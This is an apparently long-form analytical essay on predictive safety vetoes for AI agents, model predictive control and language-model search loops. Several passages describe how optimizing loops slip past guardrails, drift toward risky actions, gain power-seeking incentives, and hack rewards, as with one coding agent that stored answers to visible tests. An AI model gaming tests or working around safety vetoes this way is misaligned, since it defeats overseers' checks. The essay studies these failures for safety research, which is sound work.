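In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested predictive vetoes on agents built from four language models. In office-style digital tasks, the veto raised the safety scores of all four by 2.7 to 10.1 points out of 100. Task completion fell by 1.2 to 8.4 points for three of them and barely changed for the fourth. In simulated household tasks, the share completed with confirmed safety rose from 20% to 33% for one model and fell for the other three. With the veto, the models also had to process 6.3 times as much text in the digital tasks and 3.2 times as much in the household tasks.

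When the agents could consult the predictor but were free to ignore it, the digital safety score rose for two models and fell for two. So the power to block seems to have mattered more than the information. But some of the gain from blocking may have depended little on good forecasts. When Zhao and colleagues inverted one model's predictions, its safety score rose to 90, higher than with the normal predictions, but its task completion fell from 82 to 14. An agent that completes so few tasks has fewer chances to break rules. The predictors in the main comparison were the same language models that proposed the actions, nothing like a trained Scientist AI, so these results are evidence only about today's vetoes.

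The firm's own maximizing loop can supply the proposals as well. Write r(a) for the rise in the log-odds of harm from action a. The composite then selects

$$a^{*} = \arg\max_{a \in A,\; r(a) < \alpha} V(a)$$

This is constrained maximization, because the veto removes some candidates and the loop picks the highest-scoring one from the rest. Here, H is a serious quarrel with another depot.

| Action | Parcels delivered | Rise in log-odds of a quarrel |
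|---|---|---|
| Take the other depot's vans without permission | 1,300 | 4.0 |
| Take them overnight and return them by morning | 1,240 | 0.9 |
| Hire temporary drivers | 1,120 | 0 |

The loop takes the vans overnight with a threshold of 1 and hires drivers with a threshold of 0.5. It maximizes parcels in both cases, so when riskier actions yield more parcels, it will tend to choose actions just within the threshold.

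Even a low miss rate matters when the candidate set is large. If the set includes 100 harmful actions that all score higher than any safe one, and the veto misses each with an independent probability of 5%, then at least one gets through 99.4% of the time. The loop then selects a harmful action without any intention to get past the veto. If one predictor supplies both forecasts, their errors may also be related, since a mistake about the situation could make an action look both more profitable and less harmful. *AI Safety* recommends supplementing the predictor with controls that are at least partly independent of it, which would help here.

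### When doing nothing is risky

Bengio and colleagues say that an agent needs a conservative default action or policy to fall back on when its proposal looks more dangerous. A predictor can abstain by leaving a question unanswered, but a van on a motorway can't safely abstain by stopping where it is. The van's default might be to pull in at the next safe place, and the firm's might be to keep to the last timetable that a person approved.

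Suppose the firm delivers insulin, a storm is coming, and the default is to keep the vans in the depot. The predictor puts the chance that a patient comes to serious harm at 20% if the vans stay, 19% if they take the coast road, and 2% if they take the inland road. Both routes are safer than the default, so both pass the veto. If the coast road allows more deliveries, the parcel-counting loop chooses it, although the inland road is far safer. The veto blocks actions that are much riskier than the default, but it doesn't make the firm choose the safest one. For that, the firm would have to include harm to patients in the score or require every action's risk to be close to the lowest available.

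### Small risks over many approvals

A dangerous series of actions can pass a veto one step at a time. Suppose the threshold is a 0.6 increase in the log-odds of an accident, and each of ten weekly changes to the firm's schedules raises the log-odds by 0.5. Every change passes because each comparison starts from the risk left by the earlier changes. Together they raise the log-odds by 5, which takes the risk from 0.1% to 12.9%.

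For this reason Bengio and colleagues set a second limit, on the rise in risk over the whole deployment. If the number of releases is capped, designers could divide the total allowance among them or track how much has been used. Either method requires them to show how the separate rises combine, which the paper leaves to future work. Dividing the allowance also blocks actions that add little risk. If the firm accepts a total rise of 1 over ten weeks, each week gets 0.1, and at a background risk of 0.1% that blocks any action that raises the risk to about 0.11% or more.

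Some risks are easier to add up than accident risk. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026), a theoretical study of which safety policies a guardrail can enforce, uses the example of an assistant that can send money. One policy caps the total that the assistant may transfer to any one recipient in a day. A monitor can enforce the cap by keeping a running total, even if the assistant splits a large payment into small ones. The firm cannot keep a running total of accident risk in the same way, so it has to rely on forecasts.

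These forecasts get worse the further ahead they look, at least for current language models. Zhao and colleagues found that several models missed many more risky cases when they had to predict beyond the next action. The models' overall accuracy sometimes barely changed, because most actions are safe and a model can be right about those while missing the dangerous ones. In another test, the researchers ran each proposed action in a separate copy of the environment before the agent carried it out. Agents with this reliable evidence about the next step still broke safety rules later in the task.

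### Who decides what counts as harm

The predictor can estimate the probability of H, but people have to define H. Bengio and colleagues call this a normative decision that humans should make. Bengio has said that defining right and wrong "should be a social choice", and that society should also decide how much risk to accept for each kind of harm.

In his design, people can describe H in ordinary language. If the description is ambiguous, the predictor spreads its probability over the possible readings. Suppose H is "damage to another depot's business". If the predictor gives a 30% probability to a reading that includes overnight borrowing, the estimated risk of borrowing the vans is at least about 30%, and the veto will probably block it. This helps when the description is vague, but it doesn't cover harms that nobody thought to mention. If the description leaves out exhausted drivers,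 the veto will allow a schedule that exhausts them.

The 2026 paper says that a definition of harm that could withstand optimization pressure would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself, but that H doesn't have to be perfect for the paper's purposes because it affects only the guardrail and the analysis. That is fair for a predictor that answers questions and has no stake in the results, but a maximizing loop behind the veto puts the definition under optimization pressure, because the loop will select any high-scoring action that the definition fails to cover.

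Measuring harm is a further difficulty. The 2024 paper compares a theory on which H means that harm has occurred with one on which H means that someone has recorded it. Both make the same predictions while the records are accurate, so no amount of data from that period can separate them. The cautious method can keep both theories in its set, so if the true theory counts tampering with the records as harm, the veto can block the first attempt. An average across theories would count that warning only in proportion to the theory's probability.

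### A proposed agent with the veto built in

A veto doesn't produce plans, and Bengio accepts that businesses want agents. He told 80,000 Hours that LawZero's next step after the guardrail is an "agentic Scientist AI". Its developers would use the predictor to estimate how likely an action is to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal, and build a policy from those estimates.

Asking the predictor only whether an action will both succeed and be safe is not enough to keep the agent safe. Suppose one action has a 60% chance of success and a 99.9% chance of being safe, while another has a 95% chance of success and a 90% chance of being safe. If success and safety are independent, the combined probabilities are 59.9% and 85.5%, so a loop that maximizes the combined probability chooses the second action, which has a 10% risk of harm. A separate limit on the risk of harm, set below 10%,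 would rule that action out. Bengio's plan keeps such a limit as a guardrail.

Wiblin told Bengio that critics had thought it too easy to turn the oracle into an agent in this way. He asked whether the plan was to do basically that while preserving some of the original model's safety, and Bengio said yes.

Bengio wants to prevent the policy from exploiting the guardrail's mistakes, which could happen if developers trained the two separately and the policy was much more capable. He proposes training them jointly as one network that answers policy questions about the probability of actions and guardrail questions about the probability of harm. The network would also estimate how reliable its answers are. The system could then reject an action when the harm estimate was unreliable, and developers could avoid optimizing the policy too strongly in those cases. He expects that the same kind of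 mathematics he uses for the predictor can be used to show that such an agent has only an exponentially small chance of achieving a "challenging and harmful" goal through its own actions.

This answers part of the objection. A policy that has never trained against the guardrail has had less opportunity to learn its weak points, and a system that declines to act when it is unsure will avoid many errors. But the system still selects actions for their outcomes, and Bengio doesn't deny this. Its safety would depend on the definition of harm and on how often the guardrail is confidently wrong. Using one network for both jobs also loses the independent check that makes a separate guardrail attractive.

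The way the policy selects actions would also matter. In *Bayesian oracles and safety bounds*, the announcement of an earlier talk, Bengio asked whether an oracle could drive an agent by "sampling actions that help to achieve goals". Sampling from ordinary proposals would limit how much more likely any one action becomes, as conditioning on a good outcome does, but a maximizing loop would impose no such limit.

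Joint training protects only people who use the whole system, including the guardrail. Anyone who can query the predictor freely can write a maximizing loop without the guardrail, and Bengio says that someone who wanted AI to replace humanity could remove it. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* calls this a governance problem because no theorem about training can establish "that no one will add a scaffold".

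The published mathematics doesn't yet cover the proposed agent. The 2024 paper bounds the harm from a single action, given exact probabilities that nobody can compute for realistic problems. It leaves open how to correct for a learned predictor's errors, including how to ensure that the proposing agent hasn't found loopholes in the risk estimates. The 2026 theorem on dangerous predictors doesn't extend to agents built on the predictor, which LawZero described in July 2026 as a subject of its current research. In the interview, Bengio called the agentic version the most ambitious part of the programme and said it "might take more years than months".

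## Model predictive control as an engineering precedent

Bengio's agent is still a research plan, but engineers have run predictors inside optimizing loops since the 1980s, when oil refineries and chemical plants took up model predictive control (MPC). *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (Lee, 2026) also describes its use in walking robots, drones and model racing cars. An MPC controller predicts how a physical system, which engineers call the plant, will respond to different series of inputs. It assigns a cost to each predicted result and searches for the series with the lowest cost. The controller has the same four parts as the delivery firm's composite, with the negative of the cost as its score.

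In each cycle, the controller measures the plant's current state and solves this problem:

$$\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{N-1}} \; \sum_{i=0}^{N-1} \ell(x_i,u_i) + \Phi(x_N) \quad \text{subject to} \quad x_{i+1}=f(x_i,u_i),\;\; x_i\in X,\;\; u_i\in U$$

Here x₀ is the measured state, xᵢ is the state predicted i steps ahead, and uᵢ is the input at that step. The predictor is f, and N is the horizon. The stage cost ℓ applies at every step and the terminal cost Φ to the final state. X and U are the sets of states and inputs the designer allows. The controller applies only the first input, u₀, then measures the state again and solves a new problem whose horizon ends one step later.

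### Heating a room

Suppose a room is at 17 °C and the target, or set point, is 20 °C. The heater has three settings. In an hour, the room cools by 1 °C at setting 0, warms by 0.5 °C at setting 1, and warms by 2 °C at setting 2. The controller plans three hours ahead, so it has 27 plans to compare. Each hour's penalty is the square of the difference between 20 °C and the room's temperature at the end of that hour, plus 0.5 for each unit of heating. The room must never go above 20.5 °C.

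| Heater settings | Forecast temperatures (°C) | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 1 | 19, 19.5, 20 | 3.25 |
| 2, 2, 0 | 19, 21, 20 | 4, but too hot in hour two |
| 2, 1, 0 | 19, 19.5, 18.5 | 5 |
| 1, 2, 1 | 17.5, 19.5, 20 | 8.5 |

The plan 2, 1, 1 has the lowest penalty of the 27, so the controller runs the heater at setting 2 for an hour. Someone opens a window, and the room reaches 18 °C instead of 19. The controller plans again from 18 °C, finds that 2, 1, 0 now has the lowest penalty (2), and leaves the heater at setting 2. Under the original plan, it would have used setting 1 twice and ended at 19 °C.

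The predictor doesn't model windows, but the controller recovers because it measures the temperature every hour and compares plans by their predicted results from that temperature. But replanning can't make up for a lack of capacity. In Lee's example, a cart moving at 1 m/s with brakes that slow it by at most 2 m/s² needs 0.25 m to stop. If it is only 0.15 m from the edge of the safety zone around a wall, no plan will keep it out of the zone.

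### Costs after the end of the plan

A controller can replan forever and still fail if its horizon leaves out the benefits of acting. Lee shows this with a plant whose distance from the target, x, grows by a factor a > 1 at each step unless the controller acts, so that the next distance is ax + u. The controller looks one step ahead. It pays ½qx² for the current distance and ½ru² for the input, but nothing for the next distance. Its cheapest choice is always u = 0, and the plant drifts further and further away. Adding a terminal cost of ½s times the square of the next distance changes the result to

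$$x_{\text{next}} = \frac{ar}{r+s}\,x$$

The distance now shrinks whenever the terminal weight s is greater than r(a − 1). With a = 1.2 and r = 1, the distance still grows by 9% a step if s is 0.1, but shrinks by 40% a step if s is 1.

Engineers want two guarantees from a controller. Stability means, roughly, that the plant approaches the target and stays near it. Recursive feasibility means that if an allowed plan exists now, one will still exist after the controller applies the next input. A standard way to get both is to require every plan to end in a terminal set, a region around the target where a simple backup controller κ can take over. Inside that region, κ must obey all the limits and never leave the region, and it must satisfy

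$$\Phi(f(x,\kappa(x))) - \Phi(x) \le -\ell(x,\kappa(x))$$

This means the terminal cost falls by at least the stage cost of each step κ takes. After applying the first input of a plan, the controller can keep the rest and add one step of κ at the end. This new plan is allowed, so the problem remains feasible. Its cost is lower than the old plan's by at least the stage cost of the step just taken, and the new optimal plan's cost is no higher. The total cost therefore keeps falling until the plant reaches the target.

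The argument assumes an exact predictor and fixed constraints. Robust MPC tightens the constraints to leave room for errors up to an assumed size. The terminal set and backup controller are often hard to design. *On the recursive feasibility and stability of MPC without terminal constraints* (Perez, Sanchez and colleagues, 2026) replaces them with extra, more heavily weighted steps at the end of the plan. If, near the target, the optimal cost of those extra steps falls by at least half of each stage cost incurred, doubling their weight is enough for both guarantees over a region of starting states. A larger weight enlarges that region.

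Constraints can be hard or soft. An optimizer's plan must satisfy every hard constraint, but it may break a soft one if it incurs a penalty, which a large enough gain elsewhere can outweigh. Lee recommends hard constraints for physical limits and soft ones for matters such as comfort. Even a hard constraint applies only to the forecast, so the controller can break it in reality if the forecast is wrong.

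### Planning with learned predictors

Engineers can write equations for a room or a cart, but not for a robot arm handling unfamiliar objects in front of a camera, so for the arm they train a neural network as the predictor and usually search by sampling. In the cross-entropy method, the planner draws a few hundred random input sequences, forecasts the result of each, and keeps the best few. It then draws a new batch close to those and repeats the process several times. The robot carries out the first action or two and plans again. Like the firm's loop, this search favours options whose forecasts are too optimistic.

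PETS, which Kurtland Chua and colleagues published in 2018, was an early success. It trained several networks on the same data and used the differences between their predictions to estimate uncertainty. It planned about 25 to 30 steps ahead. On a simulated running robot, it matched a strong method that learned without a predictor, while using about an eighth as much data. TD-MPC2, by Hansen, Su and Wang (2024), searches only three steps ahead and adds a learned estimate of all later reward. This estimate serves as a terminal cost when its sign is reversed. TD-MPC2 learned 104 simulated control tasks with a single set of settings.

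Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, applied this kind of planning to real robot arms in two labs that had supplied none of the training data. They trained a network on over a million hours of internet video to turn images into features, which are arrays of numbers that summarize a scene. A second network, V-JEPA 2-AC, learned from under 62 hours of robot video to predict how an action changes those features. The planner scores each candidate action by the distance between the predicted features and those of a goal image. To choose one action, it samples 800 candidates in each of ten rounds and looks one step ahead, which takes 16 seconds.

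The arm always reached a target position. It grasped a cup in 65% of trials and a box in 25%. It did better at picking up an object and placing it elsewhere, but for that task people supplied three goal images, showing the object in the gripper, near its destination and in place. The planner switched from one image to the next on a fixed schedule, so people had already done the long-range planning. Assran and colleagues explain that planning further ahead is hard because forecast errors accumulate and the number of possible action sequences grows exponentially.

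Several groups extended this work in late 2026. In *RoboJEPA*, Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026) trained predictors with up to 8 billion parameters on data from 12 kinds of robot and gave the planner only an image of the final state. In *Planning as Likelihood Evaluation*, Hu, He and colleagues (2026) kept a small predictor but changed the score. Their system, S-JEPA, draws 96 samples in each of three rounds.

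| System | Horizon | Goal | Task | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2-AC | One step | Three images in turn | Pick and place a cup | 80% |
| | | | Pick and place a box | 65% |
| RoboJEPA (8 billion parameters) | Several steps | Final image only | Grasp | 67% |
| | | | Lift | 50% |
| | | | Pick and place | 27% |
| S-JEPA | 2 seconds | Final image from each camera | Simulated table-top tasks | 57% |
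| | | Written instruction | Simulated table-top tasks | 63% |

The following systems were tested in setups too different to support a ranking. On a real arm, S-JEPA completed 85 of 100 trials from a goal image and 94 from a typed instruction, while a planner that used feature distance completed 60. *Slot-JEPA* (2026), which represents scenes as separate objects, reports 86.1% success on another robot-arm benchmark, compared with 35.2% for V-JEPA 2.1. *Fast-JEPA* (2026) cut planning time from 127 to 11 milliseconds at about the same success rate as a rival method, and it still compares candidates.

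Zholus and colleagues put a kitchen appliance between a simulated arm and its target and used the same planning method with predictors of different sizes. The arm got stuck on the wrong side of the appliance with small predictors, but went around it with larger ones that had also been trained on ten-step forecasts. A better predictor was enough to produce an indirect plan, without changing the kind of goal or the search method.

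*Recursive Self-Models for Efficient and Long-Horizon JEPA Planning* (2026) describes a task in which a robot has to open a drawer blocked by a cup. V-JEPA 2-AC succeeded in 3 of 20 trials. The paper's planner moved the cup aside first and succeeded in 12. It uses a model of its own abilities to predict which intermediate goals its lower-level planner can reach. Moving the cup is an instrumental step in the ordinary sense, because it is useful only for opening the drawer.

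### How explicit the objective is

Yann LeCun, a co-author of *V-JEPA 2* and for many years Meta's chief AI scientist, proposed a general design of this kind in his 2022 paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*. An AI would use a world model to search for the actions with the lowest predicted cost. Part of the cost would be hard-wired so training couldn't change it, and a trained critic would estimate costs further in the future. LeCun later called this "objective-driven AI". He argues that it would be safer than a language model because it could only choose actions that serve its stated objective and respect its built-in guardrails.

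The robot results give this some support. A user can change a planner's goal by supplying a different image, without retraining. Zholus and colleagues compared RoboJEPA with π0.5, a network that turns written instructions directly into movements. π0.5 did better at picking and placing, with 53% success, but never lifted an object when told to. The researchers suspect that the word "lift" was rare in its training data, which can't affect a planner that works from images. They caution that the systems' training and goals differed too much for a direct comparison.

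However, the objective is less explicit than it looks. V-JEPA 2-AC's score is a one-line formula, but it compares two arrays of 360,448 numbers each, and the formula doesn't show how heavily a spilled drink would weigh against a well-placed cup.

A score that people can read may also favour the wrong action. Hu and colleagues tested this in a simulation where a wall had two door slots, only one of them open, and the goal lay just beyond the wall, between the slots. The planner couldn't see which slot was open. Aiming for a slot leads either through the wall or up against it, and the average of those two futures is further from the goal than a spot against the wall directly opposite the goal. A planner that scored plans by distance to the goal therefore tended to stop at that spot and reached the goal in only 42% of cases.

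Their own score raised this to 86%. They add noise to the goal's features and have the predictor reconstruct the original, given a candidate action. The reconstruction error is the cost, because the predictor reconstructs the goal more accurately when it assigns the goal a high probability given that action. This score works better than a hand-written distance, but it depends on the predictor itself, so a designer who wants a separate objective that people can audit may have to accept worse performance.

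Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, raised a more basic objection in 2023. He argued that nobody knows what to put in LeCun's hard-wired cost to make a very capable system kind or obedient, and that the trained critic might generalize from it in unintended ways. I think LeCun's argument is strongest for tasks like heating a room, where people can state almost everything they want in terms of quantities the predictor forecasts.

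### Why heating controllers don't seek power

In a 2019 exchange on Facebook, the computer scientist Stuart Russell argued that even a robot sent to fetch coffee has a reason to prevent its own shutdown. LeCun answered that only very foolish designers would build such a machine without safeguards. Industry has relied on MPC for decades with no reports of a heating controller seeking power, which seems to support LeCun. But a heating controller has few actuators, a model that covers only the plant, a short horizon and hard constraints. Each of these undermines one of the four premises in the general argument for power-seeking, so it isn't obvious which of them explains why heating controllers don't seek power.

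Suppose managers are meeting in the heated room this afternoon to set the building's budget, and they will buy a stronger boiler if the room is cold. A cold afternoon would add 40 to the controller's total penalty, but the new boiler would then reduce the penalty by 0.5 a day by keeping the room closer to 20 °C. A controller with a general predictor, a one-year horizon and no lower limit on temperature would turn the heating off, because doing so would reduce its total penalty over the year by 365 × 0.5 − 40 = 142.5.

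That controller's only actuator is a heater with three settings. This limits the ways it can gain anything, but some remain, because a general predictor can forecast how people will react to the temperature. Tallinn's imagined optimizer likewise needed only the ability to send data.

If the predictor covers only the plant, the plan disappears. The forecast for a cold afternoon then includes the extra cost of 40 but no boiler, so the controller heats the room. It would do the same with a one-year horizon and no constraints. Giving it an email account would not change this, because the model would forecast the same temperatures whatever the controller wrote. I think this is the best of the four explanations, but it cannot apply to a general predictor of the world, which by definition covers more than the plant.

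Controllers gather resources when their models include those resources. An MPC controller with a hot-water tank will fill it while electricity is cheap, and the robot moved the cup because its predictor covered cups and drawers. The record of MPC is therefore good evidence that a maximizing loop alone isn't enough to produce power-seeking, but only weak evidence about a loop whose predictor covers people, money and the loop's own off switch.

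A short horizon also rules out the boiler plan, whose benefits come only after 80 days. A general predictor could keep a short horizon, since the designer chooses how far ahead to forecast. But robot planners use short horizons largely because their forecasts get less accurate further ahead, and better predictors weaken that reason. Longer forecasts can also improve performance. When Hu and colleagues trained their predictor to look 2 seconds ahead instead of half a second, the success rate with goal images rose from 46% to 57%. A terminal cost that took account of the boiler would bring the plan back even with a three-hour horizon, for the same reason that scoring the delivery firm by its market value did.

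The set point may also be part of the explanation. According to *On generalized terminal state constraints for model predictive control* (2012), most MPC designs track a reference. The penalty for deviating from it can't fall below zero, whereas a parcel count can always be higher. If the room already stays so close to 20 °C that the daily penalty is 0.1, a new boiler can reduce it by at most 0.1 a day and must run for at least 400 days to be worth installing. But the controller that turned off the heating was also tracking a set point, so having one reduces the incentive without removing it.

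A hard constraint that keeps the room above 18 °C during office hours rules out the cold meeting but still allows the controller to switch the old boiler on and off every minute until it breaks and the managers have to replace it. Engineers can limit the switching too, and MPC designs often restrict how fast an input may change, but they have to express each limit in quantities that the predictor forecasts. This is practical for temperatures and motor torques but much harder for a rule like "don't manipulate the managers". V-JEPA 2-AC's planner caps each movement at about 13 cm but has no constraint on what happens to the objects around the robot.

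A controller that used a general predictor could still include whatever constraints people managed to write, but it would lose the guarantee that it can keep satisfying them. Proving this guarantee, called recursive feasibility, requires a known limit on the predictor's errors and usually a terminal set. Engineers can find a terminal set for a room, but nobody knows how to define one for a model that includes the managers.

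## Language models as the predictor in a search loop

A language model can forecast how managers will react to a cold room, because its training text describes people in many situations. Few other predictors are as general, though nobody can state a limit on the model's errors. Since 2023, researchers have built loops that use a language model to forecast the result of each candidate action, then choose the action with the best forecast.

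### Two early systems

*Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model* (Hao, Gu and colleagues, 2023) introduced Reasoning via Planning (RAP), which uses one language model both to suggest actions and to predict their results. One test was Blocksworld, a puzzle in which the player rearranges up to five blocks into specified stacks. For this test, an ordinary program listed the legal moves and the model predicted how each would change the stacks. Each move's score combined the probability the model assigned to it with the number of goal conditions the predicted stacks met.

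RAP looks several moves ahead with Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of predicted positions over many rounds. At each position already in the tree, the search follows the move with the highest value of

$$Q(s,a) + w\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(s)}{N(s,a)}}$$

Q(s, a) is the estimated future score of move a in position s. N(s) is the number of times the search has visited the position, N(s, a) is the number of times it has tried the move there, and w is the weight of the second term. That term is larger for moves the search has rarely tried, so the search still tries alternatives when an early guess looks promising.

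| Method | 2-move puzzles solved | 4-move | 6-move |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-33B writes one plan | 17% | 2% | 0% |
| LLaMA-33B writes ten plans, and any may succeed | 23% | 7% | 0% |
| LLaMA-33B with 20 rounds of search | 100% | 88% | 42% |
| GPT-4 writes one plan | 50% | 63% | 40% |

Extra attempts alone don't explain the gain. But the search also had a list of legal moves and a program that compared each predicted position with the goal, which the model writing a plan did not have. On school mathematics problems, where the model had to propose the steps itself, search added much less. A single written solution was right 29.4% of the time, a majority vote over ten solutions 46.8%, and ten rounds of search 48.6%.

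*Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes WebDreamer, which applies the idea to websites and is closer to the delivery firm's loop. The language model GPT-4o proposes several clicks or text entries and discards the irrelevant ones. It then describes in words how each remaining action would change the page, and rates each predicted result as complete (1), on track (0.5) or incorrect (0). The program averages several ratings for each action and executes the action with the highest average.

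In a set of tasks on real websites, WebDreamer succeeded 37% of the time, compared with 26% for the same model acting without forecasts. On copies of websites that the researchers could reset, WebDreamer took two to three times as long as the model acting directly, while a method that searched by clicking through the copies took roughly nine to twelve times as long. That method succeeded more often than WebDreamer, 26% compared with just over 23%, but it relied on being able to undo its actions, and a real shop may not let an agent cancel an order.

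WebDreamer looked one step ahead in the main tests. Looking two or three steps ahead still beat acting directly, but by less, because the model simulated clicks on items that weren't on the page it had predicted. *Web Agents with World Models* (2024) gave an agent based on GPT-4o-mini a separate small model trained to predict web pages, and its success rate on another set of web tasks rose from 9.4% to 13.5%.

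### Forecasts from code, and forecasts that only remind

Some of the strongest successors use a language model to write the predictor rather than to act as one. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that translates a game's rules into Python and runs tree search on the resulting program. The system matched or beat the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro in most of the games tested.

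*World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026) compares a language model with a verified program as the predictor in a simulated software project. The score was the amount of work shipped minus penalties for bugs and poor code. A planner that tried every sequence of three actions in the program scored 7.5, the same as one that planned in the real environment. A simple rule with no forecasts scored 5.0, and random actions scored 3.8. A planner that looked two steps ahead using the language model's forecasts scored 0.0 and took 86 seconds per run, compared with 0.03 seconds for the program. This was a single environment with exact rules, which is much better suited to code than a workplace full of managers would be.

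Even when a loop with a language model works, accurate forecasts may not be the reason. Chen and Chen (2026), in *Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents*, tested a one-step loop like WebDreamer's on household tasks in a text game. The model proposed up to four actions, wrote a forecast for each and rated each from 1 to 9, and the program executed the highest-rated one. They then changed only the note that the model read about each action before rating it. With the language model Qwen-27B, the results were:

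| Note about each action | Correct choice at a single decision | Whole tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.3% | 81.3% |
| The model's own forecast | 85.2% | 90.3% |
| Its forecasts, shuffled among the actions | 78.2% | 76.1% |
| A reminder of what the agent last saw there | 85.3% | 87.3% |
| The true result | 93.8% | 88.8% |

True results improved single decisions, but the model's own forecasts did not. Over whole tasks, the forecasts helped as much as the true results, even though the object the model predicted it would find was absent about two times in three. A reminder containing no prediction gave two thirds of the benefit. Chen and Chen conclude that the forecasts mostly restate what the model already knows at the moment it has to choose. Without candidate ratings, Qwen-27B completed 74.6% of the tasks. A second model, Gemma-31B, completed 77.6% acting directly and 76.9% with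 the full loop, so the eight extra calls per step did not improve its completion rate.

The forecasts also leaned towards success. Llama-8B, the smallest model, forecast success in 86% of the cases where an action was impossible, and the two larger models did so in about a quarter of them. A maximizing loop tends to select these errors.

Other people's choices make forecasting harder still. *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (2026) finds that an agent playing the board game Diplomacy gains more territory by comparing more candidate moves when the language model is given what all the players will do. Without that information, comparing more moves with the same model brings almost no benefit. Plans for gaining power over people usually depend on forecasting what other people will do, so current language models may be weak at correctly forecasting what extra options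 would bring, which is the first premise of the power-seeking argument.

### Whether search changes unsafe behaviour

No published experiment seems to compare a language-model agent with and without a search loop over forecast outcomes and count how often it breaks rules or gathers access it doesn't need. The nearest experiment, in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026), used a robot. A network proposed up to 75 short movements, and a physics simulator forecast the outcome of each. The program gave equal weight to task progress and to avoiding predicted safety violations, such as touching a simulated human hand. The researchers compared the results from an accurate simulator with those from one containing deliberate errors.

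| Forecasts | Trials with a violation, one candidate | Trials with a violation, 75 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 10.3% | 4.5% |
| With errors | 10.3% | 9.1% |

Across all 60 tasks, search made the robot safer, though only slightly when the forecasts were wrong. In one task, violations doubled from 40% to 80% as the number of candidates rose from 5 to 50, but Khattar and colleagues picked that task to illustrate the problem and ran it ten times at each setting. A version that discarded every movement with a predicted violation gives stronger evidence of the problem. On the same saved decisions, it still selected 95 unsafe movements with 5 candidates and 161 with 75. The score in this experiment penalized violations, so the overall improvement is weak evidence that search would also improve safety in a loop that scores only task completion.

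Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, give a theoretical reason for such failures. Suppose each candidate has a 1% chance of being unsafe but still passing the safety filter and outscoring every possible safe candidate. As with the firm's sampled proposals, the danger grows with the number of independent candidates. The probability that the loop selects an unsafe action is at least 63% for 100 candidates and 99% for 500. Wachi and colleagues prove that this can happen even when the average errors of the filter and the score are arbitrarily small, because rare large errors can determine which candidate scores highest while barely changing the average. The result doesn't cover tree search, whose candidates aren't independent.

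*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) studied search without forecasts in coding agents. The agents built software while an outer program selected which version to develop further, based on tests the agents could see. Hidden tests then checked whether the same features worked together. The gap between visible and hidden test results never disappeared with more search, and in several settings it grew. For the agent Claude Code, it was 43 to 48 percentage points under all three search methods. Part of the gap may come from ordinary bad engineering, since weaker models had larger gaps, but one agent produced a 2,900-line "compiler" that stored the answers to the visible tests.

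Two other studies measured rule-breaking directly but did not test a maximizing loop. Zhao and colleagues, whose predictive vetoes had mixed effects, also let agents choose when to consult forecasts. In the office-style tasks, the agents usually changed their planned action after consulting one, but at most a fifth of the changes assessed counted as safety improvements. *Instrumental Choices* (2026) finds that agents rarely break rules to reach a goal, and do so more often when the shortcut is more useful or indispensable. Raising the stakes of the task had less effect. A loop that was better at finding useful shortcuts might therefore take more of them, but nobody appears to have checked. Researchers could test this by leaving an administrator password that an office agent doesn't need within its reach, and counting how often the agent takes it as the number of simulated candidates rises.

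### When the loop's choices become training data

A developer can also use the loop as a teacher. The best-known example is AlphaZero, DeepMind's 2017 program for chess, shogi and Go. In each position, its tree search spends more of its visits on the more promising moves. Training then adjusts a network to reduce

$$-\sum_a \pi(a)\log p(a)$$

where π(a) is the share of visits that the search gave to move a and p(a) is the probability that the network gives it. The sum is smallest when the two match. The network thus learns to produce immediately what the search needed many simulated positions to find, and the improved network guides the next round of search. This is a form of policy iteration. If someone then switches the search off, the network still favours moves that tend to win.

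Language-model agents now learn in similar ways. According to Li and colleagues, WebSynthesis runs tree search over simulated web pages and trains an agent to copy the successful paths. Dyna-Mind converts search trees into written reasoning that simulates several actions, compares them and picks one. The trained model then compares the actions in its own text, so there is no separate search loop that could be removed.

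Suppose the delivery firm records a year of its parcel-counting loop's choices, trains a network to copy them, and deletes the loop. In an ordinary week, the network will return "hire temporary drivers" without making a forecast. If the records include weeks with a driver shortage, it may also learn to return "reroute the vans" in those weeks. Editing the score to count miles would no longer affect these choices, because the score was deleted with the loop. The preference for parcels is now in the network's weights, so the firm would have to retrain the network to change it.

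Repeatedly training the generator on the loop's choices can also undo a limit on the size of the search, much as retraining on a quantilizer's choices undid its tenfold limit. If the loop picks the best of ten proposals and the firm trains the generator to reproduce those choices exactly, then after three rounds the generator alone performs like a search that picks the best of 1,000 original proposals, although the loop never compared more than ten at a time.

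RAP and WebDreamer use one model both to propose actions and to forecast their results, so training it to propose the winning actions would also change the weights it uses to forecast. This would break Bengio's consequence-invariant training, which forbids selecting a predictor for the effects of its answers. A separate predictor with fixed weights would avoid this, but the network that copies the loop would still favour high-scoring actions.

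### Agents trained by reinforcement learning

The leading agents of late 2026 are language models that developers have trained by reinforcement learning on tasks such as writing software. The model attempts a task, a test suite or another grader turns the result into a reward R, and the update makes the steps of successful attempts more probable. In its simplest form, the update follows the gradient

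$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(R-b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\text{attempt})\bigr]$$

where θ stands for the model's weights, π_θ(attempt) is the probability that the model produces that attempt, and b is a typical reward for the task. An attempt that earns more than b becomes more likely, and one that earns less becomes less likely. The explicit composite compares forecast outcomes each time it acts. Reinforcement learning instead compares actual outcomes during training, and afterwards the model produces its next step from the probabilities it has learned.

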